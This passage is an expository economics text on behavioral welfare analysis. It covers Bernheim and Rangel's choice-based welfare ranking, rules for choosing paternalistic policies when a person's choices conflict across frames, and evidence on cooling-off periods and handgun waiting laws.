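A policy that reverses people's choices can therefore pass only if someone excludes some choice situations from G. Excluding situations can only remove conflicts, so P* ranks at least as many pairs as before. If Dana's on-the-spot choices don't count, fruit ranks above cake, and replacing her cake with fruit passes. If her day-ahead choices don't count, the opposite swap passes, so the dispute over paternalism becomes a dispute over which situations to exclude.

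Bernheim and Rangel would exclude a choice if the person misunderstood the available options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left, step into the road and get hit by traffic from the right. In later work, Bernheim defines a mistake as a choice where the person's understanding of the options is inconsistent with the information she has, and where she would choose a different option in a setting where she understood them correctly. This definition doesn't refer to her true preferences, so it avoids the circularity of identifying mistakes by comparing choices with preferences while inferring preferences from choices that are not mistakes.

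Regret alone is not a reason to disregard a choice. Bernheim imagines a woman who picks a yellow box and finds pears in it. If she says she would have been happier with the apples in the red box, she may simply see things differently afterwards. If she says she forgot the yellow box held pears and thought it held bananas, she has identified a false belief, which is a reason to disregard the choice.

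This standard is demanding. Researchers have found that shoppers buy less when price tags include sales tax than when the tax is added at the till. That difference alone doesn't justify excluding the purchases made without the tax on the tag, because a survey in the same study found that shoppers knew about the tax. Bernheim concludes that the researchers asserted a misunderstanding without proving it, since including the tax on the tag may instead change what people pay attention to. By the same reasoning, a craving for cake justifies excluding Dana's choice only if it makes her misjudge what eating the cake will be like or lead to. Bernheim and Rangel make a similar argument that addiction causes people to misjudge, citing evidence that drugs disrupt the brain's system for forecasting rewards, so that an addict who sees a cue associated with the drug overestimates how rewarding the drug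 will be.

Dana can't settle the matter by saying which of her choices should count, because she would have to say so at some particular time. Bernheim and Rangel point out that if she answers a day ahead, her answer is one more choice made at a distance, so it can't show whether people judge better from a distance or close up. Her answer is also another choice situation, and adding it to G can create new conflicts but can't remove old ones.

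Even a nudge can pass a Pareto test when there is evidence of misunderstanding. Bernheim imagines a man who knows nothing about finance and saves nothing. Advertisements showing happy retirees on cruise ships would get him to save 10 percent of his income but teach him nothing, so his choice would be uninformed with or without them. Suppose that after working through the decision with a neutral adviser, he would save 8 percent, and would choose 10 percent over zero if those were the only options. Only the advised choices count, and by those choices 10 percent is better than zero. If advising everyone costs too much, the advertisements are therefore an improvement on doing nothing.

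An experiment by Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi, which Bernheim summarizes, applies the idea to financial education. One of its simplest comparisons is between $10 that grows by 6 percent a day for 15 days and a plain promise of $24 in 15 days, which are worth the same, up to rounding. Suppose a man would pay $15 for the plain promise but only $11 for the compounding version, and he fails a test on compound interest. That is a good reason to exclude his choices about the compounding version and value it at $15, so he could lose up to $4 by turning it down. The researchers found that teaching improved people's understanding of compound interest and raised their valuations, but did not make them better off overall. People raised their valuations indiscriminately because they had responded to the motivational parts of the lesson and not to its substance.

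### Bounds on what a change is worth

P* also gives a range for the money value of a change. Suppose that having each dessert, compared with having nothing, is worth the following to Dana:

| | On the spot | A day ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | $4 | $2 |
| Fruit | $1 | $3 |

The gain from a change can differ across the frames that count. The smallest gain is the lower bound and the largest is the upper bound. Going from nothing to fruit is worth between $1 and $3, so a policy that makes this change is clearly worthwhile if it costs 50 cents, clearly not worthwhile if it costs $4, and ambiguous if it costs $2. Going from cake to fruit is worth between a loss of $3 and a gain of $1. Excluding the on-the-spot frame would leave only the $1 gain.

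Suppose a person acts as if she maximizes money plus U(x, f), where f is the frame. The lower and upper bounds on the value of a change from x₀ to x₁ are then the minimum and maximum over f of U(x₁, f) − U(x₀, f), each plus any change in her money. Bernheim and Rangel define the bounds more generally, as the payments beyond which one outcome ranks above the other under P*.

One should calculate the bounds for a whole policy rather than add up the bounds for its steps. Going from nothing to cake is worth $2 to $4, and going from cake to fruit is worth −$3 to $1. Adding these gives −$1 to $5 for going from nothing to fruit, but the direct calculation gives $1 to $3. The summed range is too wide because it mixes frames, with one step valued on the spot and the other a day ahead.

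The width of the bounds varies in practice. Bernheim describes a study he coauthored on default contributions to 401(k) plans, in which the bounds were narrow even though one might expect them to be wide. Workers behaved as if opting out of the default were extremely costly, but most explanations of that behavior imply that the cost would look very small in some other frame. However, only workers who opt out bear this cost, and for most of them it seemed low in the first place. It therefore made little difference whether the researchers counted the cost in full or heavily discounted it.

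### When the ranking is nearly empty

In other cases P* compares very little. Bernheim and Rangel apply it to people who give everything after the present moment a reduced weight. Suppose that someone gives all later days 95 percent of the weight of today, does not otherwise discount the future, and foresees her own behavior. She can receive one of two rewards in 30 days. If every way of making the decision counts, their formula implies that the larger reward ranks above the smaller only if it gives roughly 4.4 times as much utility. This is because one can design a series of decisions in which the larger reward stays available but temptations come up along the way. She locks in the smaller reward at the start because she expects to give in to one of these temptations. Bernheim and Rangel accept that with periods this short, P* may be useful for short-term procrastination but not for retirement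 saving, unless one excludes some of the choice situations.

Mandler (2008), in *Indecisiveness in behavioral welfare economics*, shows that the problem gets worse in a society of such people. Suppose that Ann and Ben each have several jars of honey. Each would pay at most $4 for another jar but would not sell one for less than $7. Experiments often find such gaps between buying and selling prices. No sale of a jar can make both better off by P*, since the buyer would have to pay less than $4 and the seller would have to get more than $7. The present division is therefore optimal with respect to such trades. If we moved a jar from Ann to Ben and their valuations hardly changed, the new division would be optimal too.

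Now suppose that each jar Ben keeps attracts wasps that do $1 of harm to Ann. If both valued a jar at $5.50 whether buying or selling, she would gain $6.50 by taking one from him and he would lose $5.50, so a payment of $6 would leave both better off. With the gap between buying and selling prices, she would pay at most $5 and he would still want $7. No policy that moves a jar passes the test, even though the wasps do real harm. Mandler concludes that a small distortion will typically call for no policy response.

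In a standard economy with I people, the set of Pareto optima has dimension I − 1. If people's frames conflict about every good, the dimension can rise to L(I − 1), where L is the number of goods. With two people and two goods, the curve of optima becomes an area, and with ten people and five goods, the dimension rises from 9 to 45. The set of all possible allocations also has dimension L(I − 1), so almost every optimum is then surrounded only by other optima. Mandler reaches this result with a ranking that recognizes slightly more improvements than P*, which makes it harder for an allocation to count as optimal.

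Allocations far enough from an optimum can still fail the Pareto test, so not every allocation is optimal. Some kinds of conflict also enlarge the set of optimal allocations less than others. Present bias, for example, has a smaller effect because it creates a conflict between today and all later dates but not among the later dates.

Bernheim and Rangel reply that dimension is a poor measure of size. A very thin strip is two-dimensional but, for practical purposes, almost a line, and they prove that the set of optima shrinks toward the standard one as the inconsistencies in people's choices become small. The reply is convincing when the inconsistencies are small. If Ann and Ben would buy at $5.45 and sell at $5.55, the wasps would again justify moving a jar. The reply doesn't help when the gap is $3. For such cases, Bernheim argues that the ambiguity reflects the limits of our knowledge,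 and that an economist who wants sharper answers should look for evidence about which choices to exclude. Mandler notes that the problem would also disappear if one could compare and add up utility across frames.

### When people do not see all their options

Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) show in *Revealed Attention* that P* can rank two options in the wrong order, which is worse than leaving them unranked. This can happen when attention is limited, because people choose the best of the options they notice, which may not be the best of those available.

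Their example is a supermarket with two aisles and a shopper who visits only the first. She likes honey best, then muesli, then jam, then cornflakes (the product names are added here). The first aisle has room for two products. Cornflakes and jam always go there when they are in stock. Muesli and cornflakes come in boxes too big to share an aisle, and honey goes in the first aisle only if there is space left over. So whenever the store has cornflakes, the muesli is in the second aisle and she never buys it. If those are the only two products, she buys cornflakes. P* therefore ranks cornflakes above muesli, although she prefers muesli.

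Masatlioglu and colleagues infer her real preference from how her choices change as products sell out. With all four in stock, she buys jam. When the cornflakes run out, the muesli moves to the first aisle and she buys that. They assume that removing a product she hasn't noticed does not change which products she notices. Since removing the cornflakes changed her choice, she must have noticed them when she bought jam, so she prefers jam to cornflakes. When the jam runs out as well, she switches from muesli to honey. She must have noticed the jam when she bought muesli, so she prefers muesli to jam, and hence to cornflakes.

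Masatlioglu and colleagues conclude that an economist can't safely judge welfare without a theory of how people choose. Manzini and Mariotti also argue for basing welfare judgments on such a theory. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim answers a similar objection, about people who favor the top of a list. He says that the critics apply P* without first excluding the choices that their own model treats as distorted. A shopper who doesn't know about the second aisle is mistaken about her options, so on Bernheim and Rangel's criterion her choices there should not count. Masatlioglu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the framework allows such choices to be excluded.

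The reply is fair, but it means that P* is only as reliable as the evidence about what people notice. Bernheim suggests gathering it by eye-tracking, or by asking people factual questions about their options. Inferring attention from choices instead doesn't work for a shopper whose choices are perfectly consistent, because she may have considered everything or only what she bought. That method's central assumption can also fail, for example if removing one unnoticed product from a crowded shelf makes another easier to see.

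Excluding the shopper's choices also leaves no evidence about how she chooses between muesli and cornflakes, because she never sees them together in this store. The framework requires every menu to appear in G in some frame, so somebody would have to find out, perhaps by experiment, what she chooses when she sees both.

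## Rules for choosing a policy when choices conflict

Many policies that economists debate change choices that conflict, so economists can't use Bernheim and Rangel's ranking to evaluate them. A government still has to decide whether to adopt them, since keeping the current policy is also a decision.

Suppose Leo plays online bingo on ten evenings a month. He chooses to play when he decides in the evening, but not when he decides in the morning. If his morning choices reflect his welfare, each session leaves him $1 worse off, for a total of $10 a month. If his evening choices do, the ten sessions leave him $8 better off.

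A regulator can do nothing, require an hour's wait before each session, or ban the game. The wait stops Leo from playing on the six evenings when he is least keen. Judged by his evening choices, those six sessions are worth only $1 in total. The nuisance of waiting is small enough to ignore. The table shows his monthly gain from each policy compared with doing nothing.

| Policy | If his evening choices are mistakes | If they are genuine |
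|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Require a wait | +$6 | −$1 |
| Ban | +$10 | −$8 |

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good in every frame and better in at least one. Of any two policies here, the stricter is better in the left column and worse in the right, so none of the three dominates another.

### Treating a person's frames like different people

Naik and Reck would judge such policies by treating Leo in the morning and Leo in the evening as two citizens with opposed interests. (A revised version of the paper, which Naik dates to October 2025, also applies the approach to nudges.)

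Their model rests on three assumptions:

- Leo has true preferences, which rank all his options consistently.
- Within any single frame his choices are consistent, so every reversal comes from a change of frame.
- In at least one frame, the normative frame, his choices reveal his true preferences. The planner may not know which frame that is.

The first assumption departs from Bernheim and Rangel, who try to do without true preferences. The second excludes people who overlook some of their options, such as the shopper who never visits the second aisle, because what they notice can change with the menu even when the frame stays the same.

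If Leo would choose x over y in every frame, then x must be better for him, since the normative frame is one of them. A planner therefore has to respect unanimity among the frames by ranking x above y. Naik and Reck prove that a planner who ranks all options consistently and respects unanimity must base that ranking only on how well off Leo is according to each frame, provided there is some good he always wants more of. Their result doesn't determine how to weigh a gain in one frame against a loss in another.

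### Weighing the frames

The simplest rule gives each frame a weight and adds up. Let p be the weight on the morning frame, which one can read either as the probability that Leo's evening choices are mistakes or as a judgment about how much his morning view should count. Doing nothing is worth 0, and the other two policies are worth

wait: 6p − (1 − p) = 7p − 1

ban: 10p − 8(1 − p) = 18p − 8.

The wait is better than doing nothing if the probability of a mistake, p, is above 1/7 (about 14 percent), and the ban is better than the wait if p is above 7/11 (about 64 percent). The wait is therefore the best policy if p is between these two values.

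The lower threshold is the break-even share from the cost-benefit test, with B = 6 and C = 1. That test does not give the upper threshold, because it compares a policy only with doing nothing. At p = 1/2, the ban passes the test with an expected gain of $1, but the expected gain from the wait is $2.50.

A planner may also dislike policies whose value depends heavily on which frame is normative, which Naik and Reck call paternalistic risk aversion. This makes sense if a dollar matters more to Leo when he is badly off than when he is well off. They show that the planner's objective is then approximately the average gain minus a penalty for the gain's variance across frames. With two frames, the variance is p(1 − p) times the square of the gap between the gains, and that gap is $7 for the wait and $18 for the ban.

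Suppose p is 0.7. The ban has a higher average than the wait, $4.60 against $3.90, but its variance is 68, compared with about 10 for the wait. If the planner deducts 5 cents for each unit of variance, the wait scores $3.39 and the ban only $1.20. A planner mildly averse to variance would therefore choose the wait, while one who deducted more than about 38 cents per unit would do nothing.

The variance formula is only an approximation, and a large penalty can make it rank a policy below doing nothing even when the policy is better in every frame. Suppose a policy is worth $100 in one frame and $1 in the other, with equal weights. At a penalty of 5 cents per unit of variance, it scores about −$72, while doing nothing scores zero. The exact rule counts each extra dollar of gain within a frame for less than the one before, but always for something, and then averages across frames. It therefore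 always ranks a policy that is better in both frames above doing nothing.

### Planning for the worst case

For a planner who has no idea which weight is right, Naik and Reck adapt a theory of ambiguity aversion by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. The planner starts with a set of plausible weights, calculates each policy's average gain under each weight, and judges the policy by the lowest result. The main assumption is that a planner who cannot resolve this uncertainty prefers to hedge.

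If every weight from 0 to 1 is plausible, each policy's lowest result is the lower of its figures in the two columns. These results are 0 for doing nothing, −$1 for the wait and −$8 for the ban, so the planner does nothing. The philosopher John Rawls proposed a similar standard for societies, judging them by how their worst-off members fare.

Narrowing the set of plausible weights can change the answer. Both the wait and the ban are worth less when p is lower, so the worst case is the lowest plausible p. If the planner is sure that p is at least 0.3, the wait is worth at least $1.10 and becomes the best choice. The ban becomes the best choice if the planner is sure that p is at least 0.7. Worst-case planning therefore leads to inaction only if the planner can't rule out that p is below 1/7.

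### Minimizing regret

Manski and Sheshinski (2024) discuss another rule, minimax regret, in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*. A policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best policy for the case that turns out to be true, and the planner picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest.

If Leo's evening choices are mistakes, the ban is the best policy, the wait falls $4 short of it, and doing nothing falls $10 short. If his choices are genuine, doing nothing is best, the wait falls $1 short, and the ban falls $8 short. A planner who minimizes the largest possible shortfall, or regret, requires the wait because it never falls more than $4 short.

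A well-known weakness of the rule is that adding an option can change how it ranks the others. Suppose someone proposes cutting off Leo's internet every evening, which would be worth $20 if his evening choices are mistakes and −$30 if they are genuine. The cutoff's own largest regret is $30, so the rule would not choose it. But it raises the best possible result in the left column to $20, so the largest regret is now $14 for the wait and $10 for the ban, and the planner switches from the wait to the ban. Under the rules in Naik and Reck, the ranking of two options does not depend on what else is available.

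Manski and Sheshinski apply the rules to data from the Perry Preschool Project, an experiment that offered preschool to some children and not to others. About 67 percent of those who got preschool finished high school, compared with 49 percent of the others. (The article once gives the second figure as 47 percent, but its calculations use 49.) The planner can either make preschool compulsory, which would give a graduation rate of 67 percent, or let parents decide, but the experiment doesn't show what they would choose.

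If parents always chose wrongly, every child who would fail under at least one arrangement would fail. That could be as many as 33 + 51 = 84 percent of children, leaving 16 percent to graduate. If parents always chose well, everyone might graduate. Compulsion could therefore be up to 33 percentage points worse than choice, and choice up to 51 points worse than compulsion, so compulsion minimizes maximum regret.

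Now suppose the planner makes a modest assumption about how badly parents can choose, knowing that they either choose perfectly or choose in a way unrelated to what suits their child. The graduation rate under choice is then at least 49 percent, so choice can be at most 18 points worse. A planner who minimizes regret would now leave the choice to parents, which reverses the earlier recommendation.

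A worst-case planner makes preschool compulsory under both sets of assumptions, because compulsion guarantees 67 percent and choice might do worse. In Leo's case, the same rule led to doing nothing. The rule selects the policy with the better worst outcome, whether that policy preserves freedom or intervenes.

The case for the mild policy thus depends on the rule as well as on the facts. With the same gains in Leo's table, the planner requires the wait when minimizing regret, does nothing when planning for the worst case over all weights, and could choose any of the three policies when maximizing expected welfare. Dietrich and Jabarian's *Decision under Normative Uncertainty* (2018) shows that maximizing expected value is one of four natural rules that use probabilities of this kind, and that the four differ in their attitudes to risk.

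*The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion* (2020) argues that a planner should adopt the citizens' own attitude to uncertainty unless she has a better source of information. This rule is reasonable for a public project with uncertain results, but it helps less with Leo because he may be bolder in the evening than in the morning.

### Why welfare must be comparable across frames

All these rules compare Leo's gain in one frame with his loss in another. His choices within each frame can't show which is larger, just as Ann's and Ben's choices don't show which of them is happier.

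Worst-case planning is especially demanding because the regulator must know in which frame Leo is worse off. His morning choices show that the ban is $10 better than doing nothing, and his evening choices show that it is $8 worse. Neither set of choices shows how well off he is if the regulator does nothing. Setting both entries in the table's row for doing nothing to zero amounts to assuming that he is equally well off under that policy whichever frame is normative.

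We could just as well assume that Leo is equally well off in both frames under the ban, since he would have no bingo to value differently. Measured from the ban, doing nothing is worth −$10 or +$8, the wait −$4 or +$7, and the ban zero, so the worst-case planner chooses the ban. If we measure from the wait instead, the planner chooses the wait. The choice always matches the baseline, even though Leo's own choices stay the same.

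Weighted sums and regret don't have this problem, since they depend only on differences within each column. But they require a dollar to be worth the same in both columns. Suppose a dollar should count double if the morning frame is normative, perhaps because Leo is then poorer than he thinks. The wait now maximizes expected welfare when p is between 1/13 and 7/15, and a planner who minimizes regret is indifferent between the wait and the ban.

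Naik and Reck state two conditions under which money can serve as the common measure. There must be a baseline situation in which the person is equally well off in every frame, and any extra money in that situation must add the same welfare in every frame. The second condition can fail badly when, for example, an addict spends every extra dollar on a drug, so that the money raises the addict's welfare in one frame and lowers it in another. Naik and Reck claim only that this problem is much the same as the old problem of comparing the welfare of different people, not that they have solved it.

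If the planner cannot compare welfare between frames, the only rule left is unanimity. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, notes that without comparisons between people, all Pareto-efficient outcomes count as equally desirable. Likewise, without comparisons between frames, the planner would have no basis for choosing among the wait, the ban and doing nothing.

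### Defaults when the cost of opting out may not be real

In *Optimal defaults with normative ambiguity*, Goldin and Reck (2020) study a planner who does not know whether workers' reluctance to opt out of a default savings rate reflects a real cost or a mistake. They find that the two cases call for opposite kinds of default.

If opting out is a real burden, the employer should choose a default that suits as many workers as possible, so that few have to leave it. If the burden is mostly illusory, it may be better to set a default so unattractive that everybody leaves it. Each worker then picks a suitable rate and only has to fill in a form. An unattractive default works less well if workers also make mistakes when they choose actively.

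The seminar abstract on the University of Copenhagen page *Daniel Reck, London School of Economics* gives an estimated threshold for 401(k) plans: forcing an active choice is best if the real cost of opting out is less than 6 to 9 percent of the apparent cost, or about $120 to $180. Those figures imply that workers behave as if opting out cost roughly $2,000. A planner can use this result without knowing the real cost exactly, but has to judge whether avoiding the paperwork is worth more than $180 to a worker.

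Naik and Reck ask which default a planner should set when it is unclear how much of the opt-out cost is real. If the planner knows which savings rate a worker would actively choose, that rate is the best default however much of the cost is real, because the worker gets the right rate without opting out. More often the planner knows only what workers want on average. Using an extreme default to force an active choice then gets steadily worse as more of the opt-out cost turns out to be real. A worst-case planner who initially favors forcing a choice will switch to the average rate once the set of plausible weights on the cost is wide enough. Widening the set never moves a planner from the average rate to an extreme default.

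Naik and Reck find a similar pattern for reference points, the levels people compare what they get to. Many people dislike falling short of a reference point more than they like exceeding it, and it is unclear whether this dislike reflects their welfare. In a simple version of the model, the best reference point on every view of this question is what the person would choose if they didn't care about gains and losses relative to it. An extreme reference point can look attractive if the pain of a loss doesn't count, because people facing large losses may give up trying to avoid them and choose more sensibly. But if the pain is real, an extreme reference point makes them much worse off. Naik and Reck concede that a planner is unlikely to have this much control over people's reference points.

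### Taxing a craving that may be genuine

In the small-tax argument, biased buyers overvalued potato chips by a known amount. Suppose instead that a craving adds $1 a kilo to what chips seem worth, and the planner doesn't know whether the craving is a mistake. If there is a 40 percent chance that it is, the tax that maximizes expected welfare in Naik and Reck's model is 40 cents a kilo.

Now suppose the planner thinks the probability that the craving is a mistake could be anywhere from 20 to 60 percent. Someone who eats chips is worse off if the craving is a mistake than if it is a genuine pleasure, so the worst case is a probability of 60 percent. A planner who prepares for that case sets a tax of 60 cents.

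The result reverses for activities that people put off because they seem unpleasant. If an hour at the gym seems $1 worse at the time of choosing than in advance, people who go are worse off if the unpleasantness is real. The worst-case planner therefore gives that possibility the most weight and pays a subsidy of only 20 cents. Both answers depend on the baseline assumption that the frames agree about someone who eats no chips and never goes to the gym. It is hard to see why caution should mean high taxes on chips but low subsidies for exercise, which may be a reason to distrust the worst-case rule here.

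For people who overweight the present, Naik and Reck arrive at O'Donoghue and Rabin's standard, the person's long-run preferences, without having to call the overweighting an error. Suppose that on each of three days a person gives that day full weight and each of the other two half weight. If the planner counts the three points of view equally, each day receives a total weight of 1 + ½ + ½ = 2, so no day gets special treatment. The argument requires that people care about past days, and it fails if somebody is impatient only when young.

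### Getting further without choosing weights

Sometimes a person's choices reveal enough to pick a nudge without any weights. *Informational Requirements of Nudging* (Benkert and Netzer, 2018) studies when this is possible. Naik and Reck cite it for the point that unanimity across frames often reveals too little to find the best policy.

How much a planner can learn from people's choices depends on the kind of mistake they make. Suppose an online shopper looks only at the first page of results and buys the lamp she likes best there. She buys lamp A when the page shows A, B and C, and lamp D when it shows A, D and E. She must prefer D to the other four, so a planner can safely put D on the first page. Suppose instead that she buys the first lamp that is good enough. If she buys whichever of A and D comes first, both are good enough, and reordering them won't show which she prefers. The planner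 has to know how she searches to draw either conclusion.

Conflicting choices create a large Pareto set. To address this, Mandler (2020), in *Distributive Justice for Behavioural Welfare Economics*, adds up utilities across people separately for each group of goods. Suppose Ann and Ben share ten jars of honey and six bags of firewood. Each wavers about how much honey matters compared with firewood, but both get less from each additional jar or bag. The planner wants to maximize aH + bF, where H is the sum of their utilities from honey, F is the sum from firewood, and a and b are the unknown weights on the two goods.

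The weights a and b don't affect the best division, because moving honey between Ann and Ben changes only H and moving firewood changes only F. The best division therefore maximizes each sum separately. If Ann and Ben get the same utility from equal amounts, each should have five jars of honey and three bags of firewood.

The planner has to judge how much a jar of honey is worth to Ann compared with Ben, but doesn't have to decide for either of them how much honey is worth compared with firewood. If the utility of one good depends on how much people have of another, there may be many optima, but Mandler shows that the set of optima has dimension at most the number of goods minus one. With ten people and five goods, that is at most 4, while the Pareto set can have dimension 45.

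The sums can conflict with people's own choices. If Ann would always give up firewood for honey and Ben would always do the reverse, both would gain by trading away from equal shares. Mandler finds that such conflicts disappear when people's preferences are incomplete enough. The method is also of little use for Leo, because his conflict is over how to trade an evening's fun against money, a comparison the method avoids.

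### Whose judgment sets the weights

Whoever chooses p decides how much Leo's evenings count, the kind of judgment Bernheim and Rangel tried to postpone. Worst-case planning still requires such a judgment, because someone has to choose the set of plausible weights and the baseline.

Naik and Reck accept this. They review several ways to infer the weights from data and conclude that all of them need untestable normative judgments. One method takes well-informed people as a guide to what others would choose without bias. A study of sugary drinks, for example, used people who knew a lot about nutrition and reported no problems with self-control. But those people may have learned about nutrition because they care unusually strongly about their health, in which case their diet is a poor guide to what others want.

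They defend this by arguing that economists already make such judgments when they weigh a gain to a poor family against a loss to a rich one. Their framework separates these judgments from the facts, so others can see how much the recommended policy depends on each.

A deeper objection is that p may not be the probability of anything. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, points out that behavioral economists have found that people lack a stable ranking of their options, so such a ranking can't be the standard for correcting their choices. If Leo has no stable ranking, neither frame is normative. The weights could still express how much each of his views ought to count, but they would then openly reflect the planner's own values.

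Manski (2025), in *What is the General Welfare?*, warns that economists sometimes choose a measure of welfare because it justifies a policy they already favor. He also cites Paul Samuelson's view that an economist may legitimately work out what follows from a value judgment without sharing it. Publishing the thresholds along with the recommendation fits Samuelson's view and makes that abuse easier to spot. For anyone who accepts the figures in Leo's table and wants to maximize Leo's expected welfare, the wait is best for any p between 1/7 and 7/11. Even someone who can't decide whether a dollar should count double when the morning frame is normative would choose the wait for any p between 1/7 and 7/15.

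## Cooling-off periods and mandatory waiting times

An hour's wait looked sensible for Leo because we assumed that it would stop only the sessions he cared about least and would hardly annoy him. Real waits may bother people more than that, or stop people who would have been better off going ahead. Legislatures have required waits before handgun purchases, divorces and abortions, and have let people cancel doorstep sales within a few days. Researchers have measured some of the effects of these laws.

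### What a wait saves and what it costs

Camerer and colleagues set out a simple model of waiting in their 2003 article. An action is worth μ to a person if taken now and μ′ if taken after a delay. An unbiased person acts if μ > 0. A biased person overestimates the action's value by ε, so they act if μ + ε > 0. Biased people therefore make a mistake when μ is between −ε and zero. They lose at most ε from this mistake, so a wait can benefit them by at most ε. Anyone who still acts after the wait loses μ − μ′.

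Suppose 100 people are about to buy something. Eighty would gain $1,000 each and twenty would lose $300 each. A required wait leads half of the mistaken buyers to cancel and costs each remaining buyer $20.

| Buyers | Number | Effect of the wait on each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken, cancel | 10 | +$300 | +$3,000 |
| Mistaken, buy anyway | 10 | −$20 | −$200 |
| Deliberate, buy | 80 | −$20 | −$1,600 |

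The wait produces $3,000 in gains and $1,800 in costs. It would remain worthwhile as long as at least seven of the twenty mistaken buyers cancelled.

The table assumes that no deliberate buyer gives up. A deliberate buyer who gives up loses $1,000 instead of $20, and two of them are enough to turn the net gain of $1,200 into a loss of $760. A regulator who sees only the number of cancellations can't tell whether the wait is working, because twelve cancellations mean a net gain of $1,840 if all twelve buyers were mistaken but a net loss of $760 if two of them were deliberate.

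The right length for a waiting period depends on how fast the bias fades. Suppose the bias, ε, starts at $400 and halves every day. A buyer who would lose $300 changes their mind after about ten hours, when the bias drops below $300. It takes two days to stop a $100 mistake and four days to stop a $25 one. Each extra day prevents only smaller mistakes but still delays buyers who have thought the purchase through, so short waits provide most of the benefit. Even a long wait does little about a bias that doesn't fade. Someone who misunderstands a timeshare contract on Saturday will probably still misunderstand it on Tuesday, unless the delay leads them to reread it or ask somebody.

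### Delay before the act or reversal afterwards

The piano law delayed the sale, so the pianist lost three evenings. If the law instead let buyers take the piano home and return it within three days, she would keep those evenings, and the man who came in from the rain could still get his money back. The shop would have to collect some pianos and sell them as used, which might raise prices slightly, but for most purchases this is likely to be less of a burden than making every buyer wait. A right to return things can even benefit deliberate choosers. Someone who buys shoes online can't try them on first, so they have good reason to want to be able to return them.

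Some evidence suggests that buyers use returns to correct passing impulses. *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang, 2007) found that people were more likely to return winter clothing they had ordered on colder days. If the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F lower, the probability of a return was about 4 percent higher. The effect is small, but it is what we would expect if cold weather made people overvalue warm clothing.

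Reversal fails when the act can't be undone, and it can also fail because people do nothing. If the man does nothing, he keeps his money under a rule that requires him to go back to the shop on Tuesday to confirm the purchase, but he ends up with the piano under a rule that requires him to go back to cancel it. By Tuesday he may also want more for the piano than he would have paid for it, as Ann and Ben did with their honey. *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection* describes other pressures on people who buy at the door, including the wish to return a favor and to act consistently. A customer who has said yes to a friendly salesman may feel awkward about withdrawing.

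A right to cancel can also delay a transaction. US federal law gives borrowers three business days to cancel certain loans secured on their homes. The lender generally may not pay out the money until those days have passed, so even borrowers who are sure about the loan have to wait. Borrowers can waive the right in a genuine financial emergency.

### Why so few buyers cancel

A US Federal Trade Commission rule gives people three business days to cancel many purchases from door-to-door sellers. It covers sales of over $25 made at home and, as FindLaw notes, sales at places such as trade shows. Other federal and state laws give similar rights for other contracts.

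Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, surveyed businesses subject to cooling-off laws. The businesses reported that few customers cancel, and Sovern concluded that the protection may be illusory. Customers who were told about the right both orally and in writing were more likely to use it. This suggests that some people don't notice or understand the written notice, though businesses that explain the right aloud may also differ in what they sell and how they sell it.

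A low cancellation rate doesn't necessarily mean that the rule has failed. In an interview for Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern said that sellers may have responded to the rule by offering better deals that customers don't want to cancel. He also noted that when a customer keeps the contract, the right costs the company only some paper. If the notice costs $1 per sale and each cancellation saves a mistaken buyer $300, the rule breaks even when one buyer in 300 cancels. So the rule's benefits can exceed its costs even if hardly anyone uses it, although it does little for the many mistaken buyers who never cancel.

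Cooling-off rules have lasted despite the weak evidence for them. *Cooling off periods in franchise contracts* (Atwell, 2015) argues that they survived because government agencies' advisers found new justifications for them, moving from traditional consumer protection to the correction of behavioral biases, rather than because the rules solved the problems they were meant to solve.

The European Union has recently tried to reduce the effort of withdrawing. Its consumers have 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases without giving a reason. Since June 19, 2026, a business that sells through a website or app has had to provide a withdrawal function there, clearly labeled and available throughout the period. The customer gives their name and identifies the contract, then presses a second button to confirm. The business must acknowledge the withdrawal and record its date and time. (Ending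 a subscription after the 14 days is a separate matter.)

A customer who is happy with a purchase can ignore the button, so nearly all of the direct cost falls on sellers. That cost is limited because the right of withdrawal excludes some goods, such as custom-made ones, and customers may have to pay for return postage and for wear beyond what was needed to inspect the item. The change could also show whether the effort of withdrawing deterred online buyers. If withdrawals rise a lot, it probably did, but if they hardly rise, most buyers were probably content or didn't think about the purchase again.

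### Handguns

A cooling-off period can help prevent handgun suicides only if it comes before the buyer gets the gun, because a right to return the gun within three days would not help somebody who had already used it. According to *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States*, about 90 percent of suicide attempts with a firearm are fatal, compared with 53 percent of attempts by hanging.

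Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, collected every change in state waiting-period laws from 1970 to 2014. They compared the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a wait, typically of two to seven days, with the change in other states, allowing for differences in income, poverty, alcohol consumption and other factors. Waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17 percent and gun suicides by 7 to 11 percent.

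States that choose to adopt a waiting period may differ from others in ways that also affect violence. Luca and colleagues therefore looked separately at the Brady Act, a federal law that forced 19 states to introduce a five-day wait between 1994 and 1998. They again found a 17 percent fall in gun homicides, and a 6 percent fall in gun suicides. Homicides by other means did not change significantly. The Act also required background checks, so the estimates depend on statistically separating the effect of the wait from the effect of the checks.

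The result for suicide matters most here, because a law that prevents homicide protects other people and needs no paternalistic argument. It is also the weaker of the two results. It disappears when the researchers allow each state its own long-term trend, and some of their estimates suggest that a few people turned to other methods of suicide. By contrast, *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun* (Edwards, Nesson and colleagues, 2018) found that purchase delays reduced gun suicides by 2 to 5 percent, with no significant rise in other suicides and no significant change in homicides.

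More recent evidence comes from Wisconsin, which repealed its 48-hour waiting period in June 2015. The state's handgun suicide rate was already unusually high and rising, so a simple comparison with other states would be misleading. In *Imperfect Synthetic Controls*, Powell (2026) developed a method for such cases. The usual approach builds an artificial Wisconsin from a weighted average of other states. Powell also builds artificial versions of those other states, some of which include Wisconsin in the average, and checks whether they diverge from the real states after the repeal. He estimates that the repeal raised handgun suicides by about 30 percent over four years. The estimate is barely statistically significant (p = 0.046) and far larger than earlier ones, so the true effect may well be smaller.

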